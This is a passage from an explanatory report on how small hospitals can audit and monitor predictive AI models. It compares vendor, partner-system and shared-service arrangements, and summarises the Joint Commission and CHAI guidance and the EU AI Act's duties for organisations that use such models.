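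Auditing two models for fairness and reliability at Stanford took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months, according to Scientific American. At about 58 hours per model, a hospital with five models would need roughly 290 hours for one round of audits, or more than seven weeks of full-time work. A large hospital can spare the time, but a small one may have nobody with the skills to do the work.

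A national certificate for a model would be less useful than a doctor's licence, because a fixed model can't adapt to a new hospital as a competent doctor can. Epic's first sepsis model performed very differently at hospitals in the same network, so none of them could have learned from a national certificate how well it would work there.

A site with five events a year can't learn much from validating its model annually, however many statisticians it hires. It should formally estimate performance only when enough events have accumulated or when several sites combine their results.

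### Vendor, larger partner or shared service

| Who does the work | Main advantage | Main weakness | What the site still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Knows the software and can compare inputs across customers | Has a commercial interest in good results | Supply outcomes and insist on seeing its own figures |
| A larger partner | Has data scientists and often the same records system | Its own patients can dominate the results | Check local fields and working practices |
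| A shared service for small operators | Can pool rare events from similar sites and employ a specialist | Needs funding and common definitions | Collect outcomes and review cases |

A vendor is well placed to notice a broken data feed or a faulty update, but it should not be the only judge of accuracy, because several of Epic's models did worse in outside tests than in the company's own documents. The Association of Health Care Journalists reported in early 2025 that a federal rule required vendors of certified records software to give users information for evaluating AI tools. It also noted that the new administration had rescinded the previous president's order on AI. Because federal policy can change, a hospital should put the right to this information in its contract.

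Mercy Hospital in Ada, Oklahoma, uses the second arrangement. Oklahoma State University reports that data scientists and healthcare professionals in the wider Mercy system vet AI before and during its introduction and monitor it afterwards. This description comes from the hospital's chief medical officer and includes no performance figures. Larger systems seem to have more technical staff. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in a system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to have developed their own predictive models, after accounting for other differences. Independent hospitals monitor their models least, and they have no parent organisation to share this work.

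A shared service suits them better. Suppose 40 of the 58 hours needed to audit a model go to work that is the same at every hospital, such as reading the documentation and writing the analysis code. Ten hospitals working alone would spend 580 hours. Doing the common work once would cut the total to 220. The service could also run the pooled chart, warn every member when one finds a fault, and negotiate with the vendor for all of them.

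Zionts and Tahir report that several states are using their rural health money to create groups that will help facilities vet, select or monitor AI tools. No published study has compared the three arrangements, so the case for a shared service rests on these calculations and on the shortage of staff at small hospitals.

National versions have met political opposition. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include clinicians and companies, proposed a network of private laboratories to vet models. Palmieri and colleagues write that the Biden administration supported this approach and the Trump administration opposes it because it is concerned that an industry-heavy group could entrench the dominant vendors and act as a regulator. A service owned by small operators would reduce that conflict of interest, but it would still need data and cooperation from the vendors.

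### What the rules ask of organisations that use a model

The most direct US guidance comes from the Joint Commission, the country's main hospital accreditor, which published it with CHAI in September 2025. Under it, hospitals should validate models on local data before use and monitor them afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that monitoring should match the risk and the setting, and that a hospital may contract it out, even to its records vendor.

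The guidance was not an accreditation requirement when Palmieri and colleagues wrote, but they expect courts to use it when judging whether a hospital took reasonable care, though courts may also consider a hospital's limited resources. In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification that covers monitoring and validation and is open to critical access hospitals. It doesn't certify individual products (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*), so a certified hospital could still have a poor model.

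The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and assign competent people to oversee it. They must also ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The Act doesn't explicitly require them to measure accuracy on local outcomes.

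These duties don't apply yet because an amendment published in July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They start in 2028 for other high-risk systems, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. That group covers AI in regulated products, which in the 2024 text include medical devices.

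Annex III of the Act lists safety components in the supply of water. A model that controls pressure to prevent accidents could count as one, but a model that only ranks pipes for replacement probably would not. Mastitis models are not on the list. For most utilities and farms, the contract with the vendor will therefore matter more than the Act.
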